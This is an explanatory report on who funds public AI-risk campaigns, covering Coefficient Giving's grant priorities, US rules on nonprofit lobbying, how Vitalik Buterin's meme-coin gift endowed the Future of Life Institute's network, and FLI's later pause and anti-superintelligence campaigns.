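# Who pays for public campaigns on AI risk: the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the donors behind the pause groups

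## What are outside tactics, and what did the largest AI safety funder leave unfunded?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction caused by AI systems that escape human control. Companies and universities fund some of this work, but most of the independent work depends on philanthropy. For most of the field's history, it depended on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures or one of more than twenty other donors pays.

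The staff spent most of this money on researchers, training programmes and policy experts. Other donors have funded campaigners who try to influence governments and AI companies by first persuading the public. People who study social movements call these two approaches inside and outside tactics.

### Inside and outside tactics

Inside tactics are ways to gain influence through cooperation and access: technical research, advice to officials, and work within or alongside AI companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures the progress of AI, is an example. In 2026, its staff gave technical advice to the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under European law. They have also done paid work for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. They do not lobby or make policy recommendations. Officials and companies listen to them because they have good data.

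Outside tactics seek influence through public pressure, using open letters, advertising, protests, grassroots lobbying and election spending. In May 2023 protesters gathered outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels during an AI event featuring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, this was the first public action of PauseAI, which has since become the best-known pause group. Pause groups are organisations whose main demand is to stop developing the most advanced AI.

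PauseAI US wants that halt written into an international treaty. Such proposals usually ban training new models above a set amount of computing power and rely on tracking specialised chips to enforce the ban. The group's staff think they can be useful even without winning the treaty. They expect to have most of their effect by changing which policies politicians consider reasonable, which would make milder safety rules easier to pass.

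Many people who use inside tactics also accept that AI development might have to stop at some point. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described how this could work in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, a post about leaving the organisation. He wanted developers to watch for early warning signs of dangerous abilities and commit in advance to having protections ready when those signs appear, or to pausing until the protections are ready. His plan lets development continue until a developer fails to meet a safety requirement, while the pause groups want development to stop first and resume only once developers show that it is safe.

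### What the law lets a donor buy

US tax law sorts nonprofits into types, which determine the tactics a gift can pay for. Donors to a charity, or 501(c)(3), can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must stay out of elections and may do only a little lobbying.

Charities that opt into section 501(h) of the US tax code may spend on lobbying 20 percent of their first $500,000 of annual charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. Only a quarter of that allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, or urging members of the public to contact their legislators. A charity that spends $1 million a year can therefore spend $175,000 of it on lobbying, including up to $43,750 on grassroots lobbying. A charity reaches the ceiling when it spends $17 million a year, and its grassroots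 limit then stays at $250,000 however much more its donors give.

These limits restrict campaigns less than they seem to, because the law defines lobbying narrowly, as communications that take a view on specific legislation. A march, an advertisement about the dangers of AI or an open letter to a company normally doesn't count, and neither does a general call for a pause when no bill is before a legislature and no treaty is under negotiation. A donor can therefore fund a good deal of public pressure through an ordinary charity. But if a campaign leads a legislator to introduce a bill, the charity has to limit how much it lobbies for that bill, which is the work its supporters most want it to do.

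A donor who wants a campaign for a particular bill will usually turn to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation. It may lobby without limit, do some election work and keep its donors' names private, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must disclose its donors. When a 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC, the public record may show only the nonprofit's name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards, for this arrangement. Industry-friendly groups also use 501(c)(4)s to keep their donors private, but of the groups the article compares, only Public First Action had so far given money to super PACs.

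A donor-advised fund is a charitable account at a sponsoring organisation. The donor gives up the money and takes any tax deduction when the money enters the account, then recommends grants from it over the following years. The sponsor is a 501(c)(3), so the account cannot pay for election campaigns. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, used one to give Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025.

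### How large Coefficient Giving is

The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its staff committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is unclear whether these totals include grants for policy work.

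The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum from mid-2026, allows a comparison with other funders. Its compiler worked from public information and warns that many of the figures are best guesses. These are the five largest by expected giving in 2026:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
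| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The compiler reached $400 million by adding up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, which probably explains the difference from the organisation's own figure. Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over 70 percent of the digest's total for 2025 and a little over half of what the compiler expects for 2026. Both shares are rough, because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and because the digest omits the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that both campaigns and makes grants. No plausible correction would change the funders' ranking by size, since Coefficient Giving gave roughly eleven times as much in 2025 as the Survival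 and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for Tallinn and a few other wealthy donors.

### What the money bought

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team increased its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If the totals above include all of the team's grants, its share rose from about 27 percent to about 45 percent. In 2026 the organisation made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. That grant is more than four times what SFF gave to the whole field in 2025.

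Epoch AI's disclosures show that the research group received $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about fifty times the $451,000 it received from SFF that month. The larger sum looks like one year of a renewal that Coefficient Giving describes as $68 million over three years. Epoch has disclosed about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, nearly half of it in that one payment.

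One page of the grants database, from when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy, lists 25 AI grants, mostly from 2025. Those with a published amount total $27.9 million. The University of Oxford received $5.4 million for its AI Governance Initiative, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $3.6 million to study AI trends and impacts, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, about $3 million in general support. Smaller sums went to benchmarks, university laboratories, safety bootcamps and an initiative on export controls for AI chips. Two grants have "advocacy" in their titles, $2.32 million for Global Shield and $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy. Both groups press governments to prepare for global catastrophes, and their grants make up about a tenth of that total. No grant on the page appears to fund a protest group or a mass campaign, though one page is a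 small sample and titles are a crude guide to what grantees do.

The organisation's calls for applications follow the same pattern. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, named six subjects: technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Applicants could propose other work, but the terms would have suited a young protest movement poorly even if nobody at Coefficient Giving objected to its message. First grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year, and staff preferred to leave smaller ones to other funders. They discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims and reserved general support for groups with a record of success. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to start new organisations, asks for founders who will build "the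 research, technologies, and institutions" that the world needs to manage AI.

### Where the gap was

Coefficient Giving did fund some advocacy and public communication. In August 2023 it recommended $288,000 for a centre that puts journalists in touch with AI safety experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre*. It also supported the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement that AI extinction risk should be a "global priority" made headlines around the world. The funder counted that statement among the results of its early commitment to the field. It also gave FLI $1.9 million, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry.

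Open Philanthropy also had the legal means and the experience to fund campaigns. An affiliated body, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, can pay for direct and grassroots lobbying, according to Grantable's directory entry, *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, traces $2 million from the fund to the Real Justice PAC in 2018 and 2019, and $850,000 in 2018 to California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing, in its profile *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Berger, who made some of the early housing grants, is proud of them. In his letter he recalls that academics already agreed that zoning rules drove up housing costs, but almost no organisers or advocates were raising the issue with policymakers. Advocates of an AI pause make much the same argument about AI.

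In AI, Coefficient Giving has recently expanded its use of inside tactics, such as lobbying and government relations. The Action Fund filed two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000 with the firm Kyle House Group. Legis1, which tracks such filings, found no subject named in either. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a think-tank founder, to run its US AI policy work and government relations, as it announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

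The gap was therefore limited to protest, mass mobilisation and the demand for a pause, rather than advocacy as a whole. Part of the evidence is the lack of known grants for this work, but some grants are not public. One direct account of a refusal comes from Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US. She writes in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy told her in 2023 it would not explore a pause, either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy.

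Open Philanthropy's stated reasons are general. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team handled AI governance and policy, explained its choices on a forum on 14 November 2024, posting as lukeprog (2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He said that funding, staff and knowledge were limited, and that many useful activities were impossible for Open Philanthropy or did not suit its strengths. Because so much about AI risk was uncertain, most of the money had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge rather than to advocacy for specific interventions. In a later post, written while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft and so before July 2025, he gave his personal view that lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. In the same post, also as his own view, he credited most concrete progress to people working behind the scenes for years, "not from splashy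 public communications". In March 2026 Berger described a "diversified approach" to AI giving, with no single theory of how to make AI go well.

Elmore rejects such explanations and alleges that Open Philanthropy turned her down to serve the interests of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to the New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) reposted in November in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, his stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public. But this financial tie does not establish the motive she alleges. Moskovitz has said publicly that he fears Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that several grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies and that he wished more would. There is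 firmer evidence that donors' preferences affected funding for right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of this work, so a good opinion from the staff was not always enough to secure its money.

In the same 2024 post, Muehlhauser hoped for several more funders on the scale of Good Ventures and said the field would be healthier with a broader mix of strategies. No funder of that size took up public pressure. The money for it came from three smaller sources. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency to FLI in 2021. Jaan Tallinn gives through SFF, whose 2026 round also lists Moskovitz as a co-funder of a grant to PauseAI. Individual donors, a few of them wealthy, support the pause groups directly.

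## How did a meme coin become an endowment for the Future of Life Institute?

Before Buterin's gift, FLI was a small charity. From its founding in 2014 to the end of 2020, it took in about $13.5 million in contributions, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*, and in 2020 it reported no salaries. It had $2.4 million at the end of 2020, $537 million at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million at the end of 2022. Spending accounted for little of the drop in 2022. Some of the money was lost as markets fell, and most of the rest went to related organisations and, it seems, to a donor-advised fund.

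### How the coins reached Buterin

A meme coin is a cryptocurrency that takes its name, and much of its appeal, from an internet joke. In August 2020, an anonymous developer who goes by Ryoshi launched one called Shiba Inu, after the Japanese dog breed, and said he had given half of all the coins to Buterin, who had not asked for them. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reports that Ryoshi thought the coin would survive and grow as long as Buterin did not sell. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news, dates the transfer to 2021 and describes it as marketing. The developers could advertise that Buterin, whose Ethereum is the most widely used blockchain, owned half their supply.

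Makers of other meme coins did the same, and prices soared in spring 2021. *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, an EA Forum post, puts the peak value of the coins in his wallet at about $13 billion. MEXC gives only "over $1 billion" for the Shiba Inu coins. The higher figure fits better with the size of his gifts, one of which was worth about $1.2 billion on paper, but nobody could have sold the coins for close to $13 billion.

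Buterin thought there was a bubble and wanted to get out before it burst. In a 2026 post on X, he described phoning his stepmother in Canada and asking her to read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, which he added to another from a paper in his backpack. The sum was presumably his wallet's key, which he had split in two for safety.

He sold what he could for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and gave much of the proceeds away. The charity evaluator GiveWell received 13,292 ether, worth about $48 million at that week's price. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, received 1,050 ether, or about $3.8 million. He still had many Shiba Inu coins left, and on 12 May 2021 he announced that he had sent more than 50 trillion of them, with some other meme coins, to a Covid relief fund in India. FLI received its share the same month.

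Buterin has since said that he expected FLI to raise only $10 million to $25 million from the coins. The low estimate makes sense because a coin's quoted price is only the price of the last trade, which may have been tiny. Someone selling a very large holding soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept lower offers, while other owners notice and rush to sell first. After the gift to India, the price of Shiba Inu fell by 33 percent, cutting the coin's total market value by nearly $4 billion, to $7.6 billion. Kris Marszalek, who ran the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion coins and that the fund would probably raise much less than the headline value. FLI faced the same problem with its own coins, which it valued at $665.8 million, nearly 9 percent of the coin's remaining market value.

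### What the accounts show

The figures below up to 2024 come from the Future of Life Institute's Form 990s, the annual returns that US charities file with the tax authorities. The 2025 figures come from its audited *Financial Statements*. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Contributions | Loss on asset sales | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 2.4 |
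| 2021 | 670.5 | 123.6 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | less than 0.1 | 90.0 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | none | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | none | 46.2 | 4.3 |

The losses in 2021 and 2022 reflect how charities account for donated coins and shares. A charity records such a gift at its market value on arrival, and if it later sells the gift for less, it books the difference as a loss. The 2022 row counts only losses on assets that FLI sold, because it uses the return's revenue figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 put the full investment loss for 2022 at $150.8 million. The $60.8 million difference is the fall in value of assets that FLI had not sold.

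These losses help explain why two figures for the gift are in circulation. FLI's spokesperson told POLITICO that the gift was worth $665.8 million, which was the coins' value on paper when they arrived (Bordelon, 2024, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*). FLI had already disclosed the gift in a European Union transparency filing, at €603 million. Buterin's lower figure, "something like $500M", is roughly what FLI got when it cashed out the coins.

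The accounts do not separate the coins from FLI's other investments, so any estimate of the sale proceeds is an inference. If FLI sold nearly all the coins in 2021 and that year's whole loss came from them, it raised about $542 million, or 81% of their recorded value. If it was still selling coins in 2022 and the $90.0 million loss also came from them, it raised about $452 million. Buterin's figure lies between the two. Subtracting the full 2022 loss would leave $391 million, but that is closer to what remained of the gift after a bad year in the markets than to what the coins sold for. Even $452 million is 18 times the top of the range Buterin expected.

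### Where the money went in 2022

FLI's statements show that grants made up $372.7 million of its $379.0 million of expenses in 2022, while running the organisation cost $6.3 million. At least half of the grant money went to two new charities that FLI had set up.

The larger was Lightcone Foundation, which has no connection to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Its first return, republished by Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings, shows that it received $162,587,667 from related organisations in 2022. The foundation had no employees and ended the year with $147.7 million, nearly all of it in publicly traded securities, so by then this part of the gift was an ordinary investment portfolio. The smaller charity was the Future of Life Foundation, which plans to start three to five new organisations a year. It received $25,025,000 in 2022 and spent none of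 it that year, according to its return on Siviq.

Kindora, a database for charities looking for grants, wrongly dates both transfers to 2025. Lightcone Foundation's return for 2022 shows the same sum as Kindora's entry, to the dollar, and with investment income it brings the foundation's revenue for that year to $163.3 million. FLI also could not have made the grant in 2025, because its total expenses that year were $46.2 million. Kindora has misdated other grants too. It assigns three grants totalling $13.37 million to 2024, but Intellispect, another database of filings, shows FLI giving exactly that total to three organisations in a year that it closed with $537 million, which was 2021.

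The two new charities received $187.6 million of the 2022 grants. Most of the remaining $185.1 million probably went into a donor-advised fund. Blockchain News' *Future of Life Institute's $368 Million Fund Allocation* (2025) reports a claim by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, that FLI moved $368 million to three entities between 11 and 30 December 2022. If she is right, the third received about $180 million. The article is poor evidence on its own, since most of it tries to connect the transfers to the prices of unrelated cryptocurrencies more than two years later. But the claim fits what FLI has said. Its spokesperson told Bordelon in 2024 that the "vast majority" of Buterin's money had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets. The $187.6 million documented in the returns is well under half of what the coins raised on either estimate,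 so the spokesperson's statement can be true only if there was another large transfer.

Weiss-Blatt also claimed that the same four people governed all three recipients. The returns confirm this for the two charities, which shared four directors: Max Tegmark, FLI's president; Anthony Aguirre, now its executive director; Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark; and Jaan Tallinn. All four also sat on FLI's board, whose only other member was Viktoriya Krakovna. Lightcone Foundation reported that one of the four directors was independent, while the Future of Life Foundation reported that all four were. The lower count looks more accurate, because FLI paid all of them but Tallinn that year.

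A donor-advised fund fits the description less well, because the sponsor has the final say over grants, though it usually follows the donor's recommendations. FLI's network had used such a fund before. In 2021 FLI gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of such funds, for work supporting FLI's mission. Lightcone Foundation put another $10 million into an account there in 2022 and reported that it "closely advises and monitors" how the sponsor distributes the money.

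FLI called the arrangement routine for nonprofits with large resources. It also keeps FLI and Lightcone Foundation from being classed as private foundations, a risk for any US charity that depends on one enormous gift. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year and face prohibitive taxes on any lobbying. FLI and Lightcone are instead "supporting organisations" of the Future of Life Foundation. Because they serve another public charity, they count as public charities themselves, however few donors they have. In its 2024 return on Siviq, FLI reported all $17.4 million of its expenses as support for that foundation, on the grounds that the two share a mission.

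The Future of Life Foundation qualified as a public charity in 2022 under a rule that gives new charities five years before they have to show broad public support. By its own calculation, only about $500,000 of its first $25 million counted as public support.

### How the money comes back

FLI now keeps little money of its own and draws on the related organisations as needed. In 2023 it received investments worth $4.25 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it received another $21.05 million in investments, which its tax return lists as coming from related organisations. It sold $18.6 million of investments that year to cover its costs. On its *Finances* page, FLI reports only $85,000 in 2024 income from individual and new donors and says its endowment covered the rest of its spending.

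According to the 2025 audit, Lightcone Foundation gave FLI $45,197,838 in several grants, apparently in cash this time. The auditors note that one donor supplied 99 percent of FLI's revenue. FLI spent slightly more than it received and ended the year with $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks of spending at that year's rate.

FLI's own accounts can make it look poor, and also like a much bigger spender than it is. FLI itself held only $1.2 million at the end of 2023, so when Bordelon compared its wealth with that of the Brookings Institution in March 2024, the comparison made sense only for the whole network. FLI's expenses from 2021 to 2025 add up to $475 million, but about $385 million of that seems to have gone to the related charities and donor-advised funds. That leaves roughly $90 million over five years for staff, contractors, campaigns and grants to other organisations.

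The network has also grown. Besides FLI, Aguirre now sits on the boards of Lightcone Foundation, the Future of Life Foundation, Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Windfall Trust and Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity charity. FLI pays some costs for related organizations and bills them afterwards. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other costs, and the Beneficial AI Foundation owed it $163,034.

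### What remains

Siviq's latest balance for Lightcone Foundation is from the end of 2022, so the endowment's current size can only be estimated. At that point, entities outside FLI held about $363 million: $147.7 million in Lightcone Foundation, $25.0 million in the Future of Life Foundation and, if the inference above is right, about $190 million in donor-advised funds. This total excludes the $10 million that FLI gave the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021, which FLI may since have directed to grantees.

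FLI received $70.5 million from related bodies between 2023 and 2025, if the investments it received in 2023 came from one of them. In the other direction, Kindora lists a second grant from FLI to Lightcone Foundation, for $6.5 million. The returns for 2022 and 2024 rule out those years, so FLI probably made the grant in 2023.

The estimates below count these flows and the $4.3 million that FLI itself held at the end of 2025. They assume no new gifts, no spending by the Future of Life Foundation and no grants from the donor-advised funds to anyone outside the network. They also assume that FLI keeps spending $46.2 million a year. The first row excludes FLI's own balance and treats Lightcone Foundation as the source of every dollar that FLI drew.

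| | Left at end of 2025, no investment return | How long it lasts | Left at end of 2025, 5 percent return a year | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation alone | $84 million | just under 2 years | $106 million | 2½ years |
| Whole network | $303 million | 6½ years | $360 million | 10 years |

The central estimate is therefore somewhat over $300 million at the end of 2025, enough to last into the early 2030s. The true figure could be lower, because the Future of Life Foundation has payroll costs and so has certainly spent something, and the donor-advised funds may have paid for projects that never appear in FLI's accounts. It could also be higher if Lightcone Foundation held a lot of shares, because share prices rose much faster than 5 percent a year from 2023 to 2025.

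The biggest uncertainty is the donor-advised money, which makes up more than 60 percent of the $303 million. If it is not there, or if FLI's directors have already recommended granting most of it to others, the network's reserves are closer to $110 million. Even if it is all there, Lightcone Foundation cannot support FLI at the 2025 rate for long without strong returns or new money from elsewhere in the network.

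FLI's spending affects these estimates more than its investment returns do. At the 2024 rate of $17.4 million a year, $303 million would last more than 17 years. In 2025 FLI's expenses rose to more than two and a half times that level, and its grants to other organisations grew from $7.3 million to $26.7 million.

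## What has the Future of Life Institute spent the money on?

FLI first used Buterin's gift to train researchers. In 2021 it announced a multi-year, $25 million grants programme to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The programme's fellowships, named after Buterin, support PhD students and postdoctoral researchers who study how to keep advanced AI from causing an existential catastrophe. In 2024 FLI added a PhD fellowship in US-China AI governance.

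Coefficient Giving paid for much the same kind of work. FLI then moved towards public campaigning, and by 2025 it was spending more on marketing and communications than on payroll. It also gave away more that year than it had promised for the whole 2021 programme.

### The 2023 pause letter

In its early years FLI tried to win the AI companies' support. In 2015 it published an open letter asking for more research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls, and it lists 11,251 signatures. In 2017 it gathered more than 100 prominent people in technology at Asilomar, California, where they drew up 23 principles for AI research. The endorsers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026).

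On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a very different letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. If the laboratories refused, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. Very few companies could build anything more powerful than GPT-4 at the time, so the pause itself would not have affected most AI development.

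Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed the letter, as did Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

FLI has not published what the letter cost, but it was probably cheap. The work consisted of writing the text, recruiting prominent signatories, checking names and running a website. FLI's 2025 payroll, divided among the roughly 35 full-time staff it reports, comes to about $12,000 per person per month. At that rate, ten people working full-time on the letter for a month would have cost about $120,000, less than 1 percent of what FLI spent in 2023.

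No leading laboratory paused, and the companies went on to build much more powerful models. But the letter got worldwide press coverage, and PauseAI held its first protest two months later. It is hard to say how much of the debate FLI started, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already put AI in the news.

### Lobbying and policy work

FLI lobbies in Washington through the law firm Dentons. Its lobbying disclosures total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to the disclosure-tracking site congress.wiki, or about 1 percent of what FLI spent in 2025 alone. The total excludes the ad campaigns described below because the disclosure rules do not cover advertising to the public.

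FLI also does policy work that counts as inside tactics. It ran an 18-month project with the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a science policy organisation, on how AI affects biosecurity, cybersecurity, nuclear command and the military. The two organisations held meetings for experts and policymakers, published reports and finished the project in May 2026. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners.

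FLI pressed in Brussels for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Risto Uuk, a member of its staff, writes a newsletter on the law, one of several policy newsletters FLI publishes. FLI is also listed in the German parliament's lobby register, which includes its 2025 accounts. Those accounts do not separate European lobbying from other spending, and a sister organisation, Future of Life Europe, may pay some of the cost.

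Future of Life Action and Research, a 501(c)(4) affiliate of FLI, seems to have done little by the end of 2025. It then owed FLI only $2,883 for payroll and other shared costs, a tiny fraction of what the Future of Life Foundation owed. One day's balance is weak evidence about a whole year, since the affiliate could have paid its own bills or settled earlier ones. But an organisation running a large lobbying campaign with FLI's staff would probably have owed more.

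### What the 2025 accounts show

The Future of Life Institute's audited accounts break down its $46.2 million of expenses in 2025 by type:

| Expense | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | $26.7 million | 58% |
| Marketing and communications | $5.8 million | 13% |
| Payroll | $5.0 million | 11% |
| Legal and professional fees | $4.4 million | 9% |
| Contracts and awards | $2.0 million | 4% |
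| Travel and events | $1.7 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $0.6 million | 1% |

FLI's spending on its own activities nearly doubled, from about $10.1 million in 2024 to $19.5 million. Grants grew much faster and made up two-thirds of the total increase in spending.

The auditors put all the grants under one heading and do not name the recipients, so the accounts do not show how FLI divided them among research, policy and campaigning. Public campaigning would make up about an eighth of FLI's spending if it included only marketing and communications, and about 70 percent if it also included all the grants. Both extremes are unlikely, because FLI's grant programmes include the research fellowships, but it also runs a Digital Media Accelerator, which supports people who make online videos and other content about AI, and has made a grant to PauseAI.

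The payroll figure includes $470,826 for one member of FLI's board, and another received $333,185 in consulting fees. The auditors don't name either of them. They report that FLI did no fundraising in 2025, which is unusual for a campaigning organisation. Most such groups have to keep donors or members happy, but FLI could rely on Lightcone Foundation for almost all its income.

### From a pause to a ban

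FLI has run four large public campaigns since October 2025. It has not published evidence that any of them changed public opinion or policy, and it has disclosed a budget for only one.

| Campaign | Main audience | Message | Disclosed cost | Known participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Governments and the press | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | None | More than 700 early signatories |
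| Protect What's Human, February 2026 | Residents of five states | Regulate AI so that it does not replace people | Up to $8 million | No audience figures |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Civil society groups and legislators | 33 principles for keeping AI under human control | None | About 900 people and 313 organisations by July 2026 |
| Pro-Human Assembly, September 2026 | Congress | Act faster to restrain AI | None | More than 650 participants |

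The October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. In 2023 FLI had asked for a pause that would end after six months unless extended. The 2025 ban had no set end date, and the statement gave no test for deciding when its two conditions had been met.

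The early signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, as well as five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. They also included the conservative broadcasters Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon. Bannon had been a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term. FLI released the statement with a poll that it said showed Americans did not want superintelligence.

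### The New Orleans meeting and the declaration

In early 2026 FLI set out to turn this list of names into a coalition. It invited about 90 people from civil society to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and none of them knew who else was coming until they entered the room. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, said FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had already tested the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. Allen attended both meetings.

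The meeting took place on 26–28 January 2026, the date given in both the text of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and the organisers' page for participants. G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, an account by one of the organisations that signed the declaration, also places the meeting in January 2026. Nguyen puts it in early January 2026. The Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), a machine-written article, puts it in January 2025 and also confuses the declaration that came out of the meeting with the October 2025 statement.

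The Future of Life Institute invited people from a wide range of groups, according to the biographies on its page for participants. They included staff of the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, and groups for parents whose children had been harmed online. People from the AI safety field also took part, including the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US.

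FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its Futures Program, told Nguyen this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate the discussion at other events. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said some of the people FLI had worked with in 2017 now ran companies racing one another. He thought only the US government could have restrained them, and it was now backing them instead.

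Participants agreed on more than Allen had expected. Even the least popular position in the declaration had the approval of 94 percent of them. That figure reflects FLI's choice of guests more than national opinion, since FLI had left out the people most likely to object. The Daily Perspective also points out that the signatories want democratic support for major decisions about AI, yet the meeting behind the declaration was secret.

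FLI published the result on 4 March. The 33 principles fall into five groups: human control, concentration of power, family and childhood, personal liberty, and company accountability. One principle repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. Others would deny AI systems legal personhood, make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm, and require companies to test chatbots before release for their effect on suicidal thoughts. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a teachers' union that signed because of the child safety clauses has not necessarily endorsed the ban.

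The unions and churches nevertheless gave FLI the support of organisations with large memberships outside technology, which it did not have in 2023. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its website also lists PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

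Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, missed the meeting but helped draft the text. She told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself, and that a larger coalition had to start with a statement of principles. Allen was more doubtful about what FLI could achieve by organising. He thought that a document might inspire a movement, but that no amount of money or media could create one.

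Since then, Ekō, an online campaigning group, has been trying to collect a million signatures from the public through the petition site *Pro Human Declaration*. Aguirre and the investor Frank McCourt have also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which brings together more than 50 organisations to coordinate policy and develop campaign messages.

FLI's best evidence of public support is a poll of 1,004 likely voters, which it ran with the polling firm Tavern Research on 19 and 20 February. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports 83 percent support for the most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77 percent for a ban on exploiting children's emotional attachment to AI. Nguyen gives 80 percent, the average of those two figures, for a principle that combines them. The least popular principles, which oppose monopolies and concentrated control, still had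 69 percent support.

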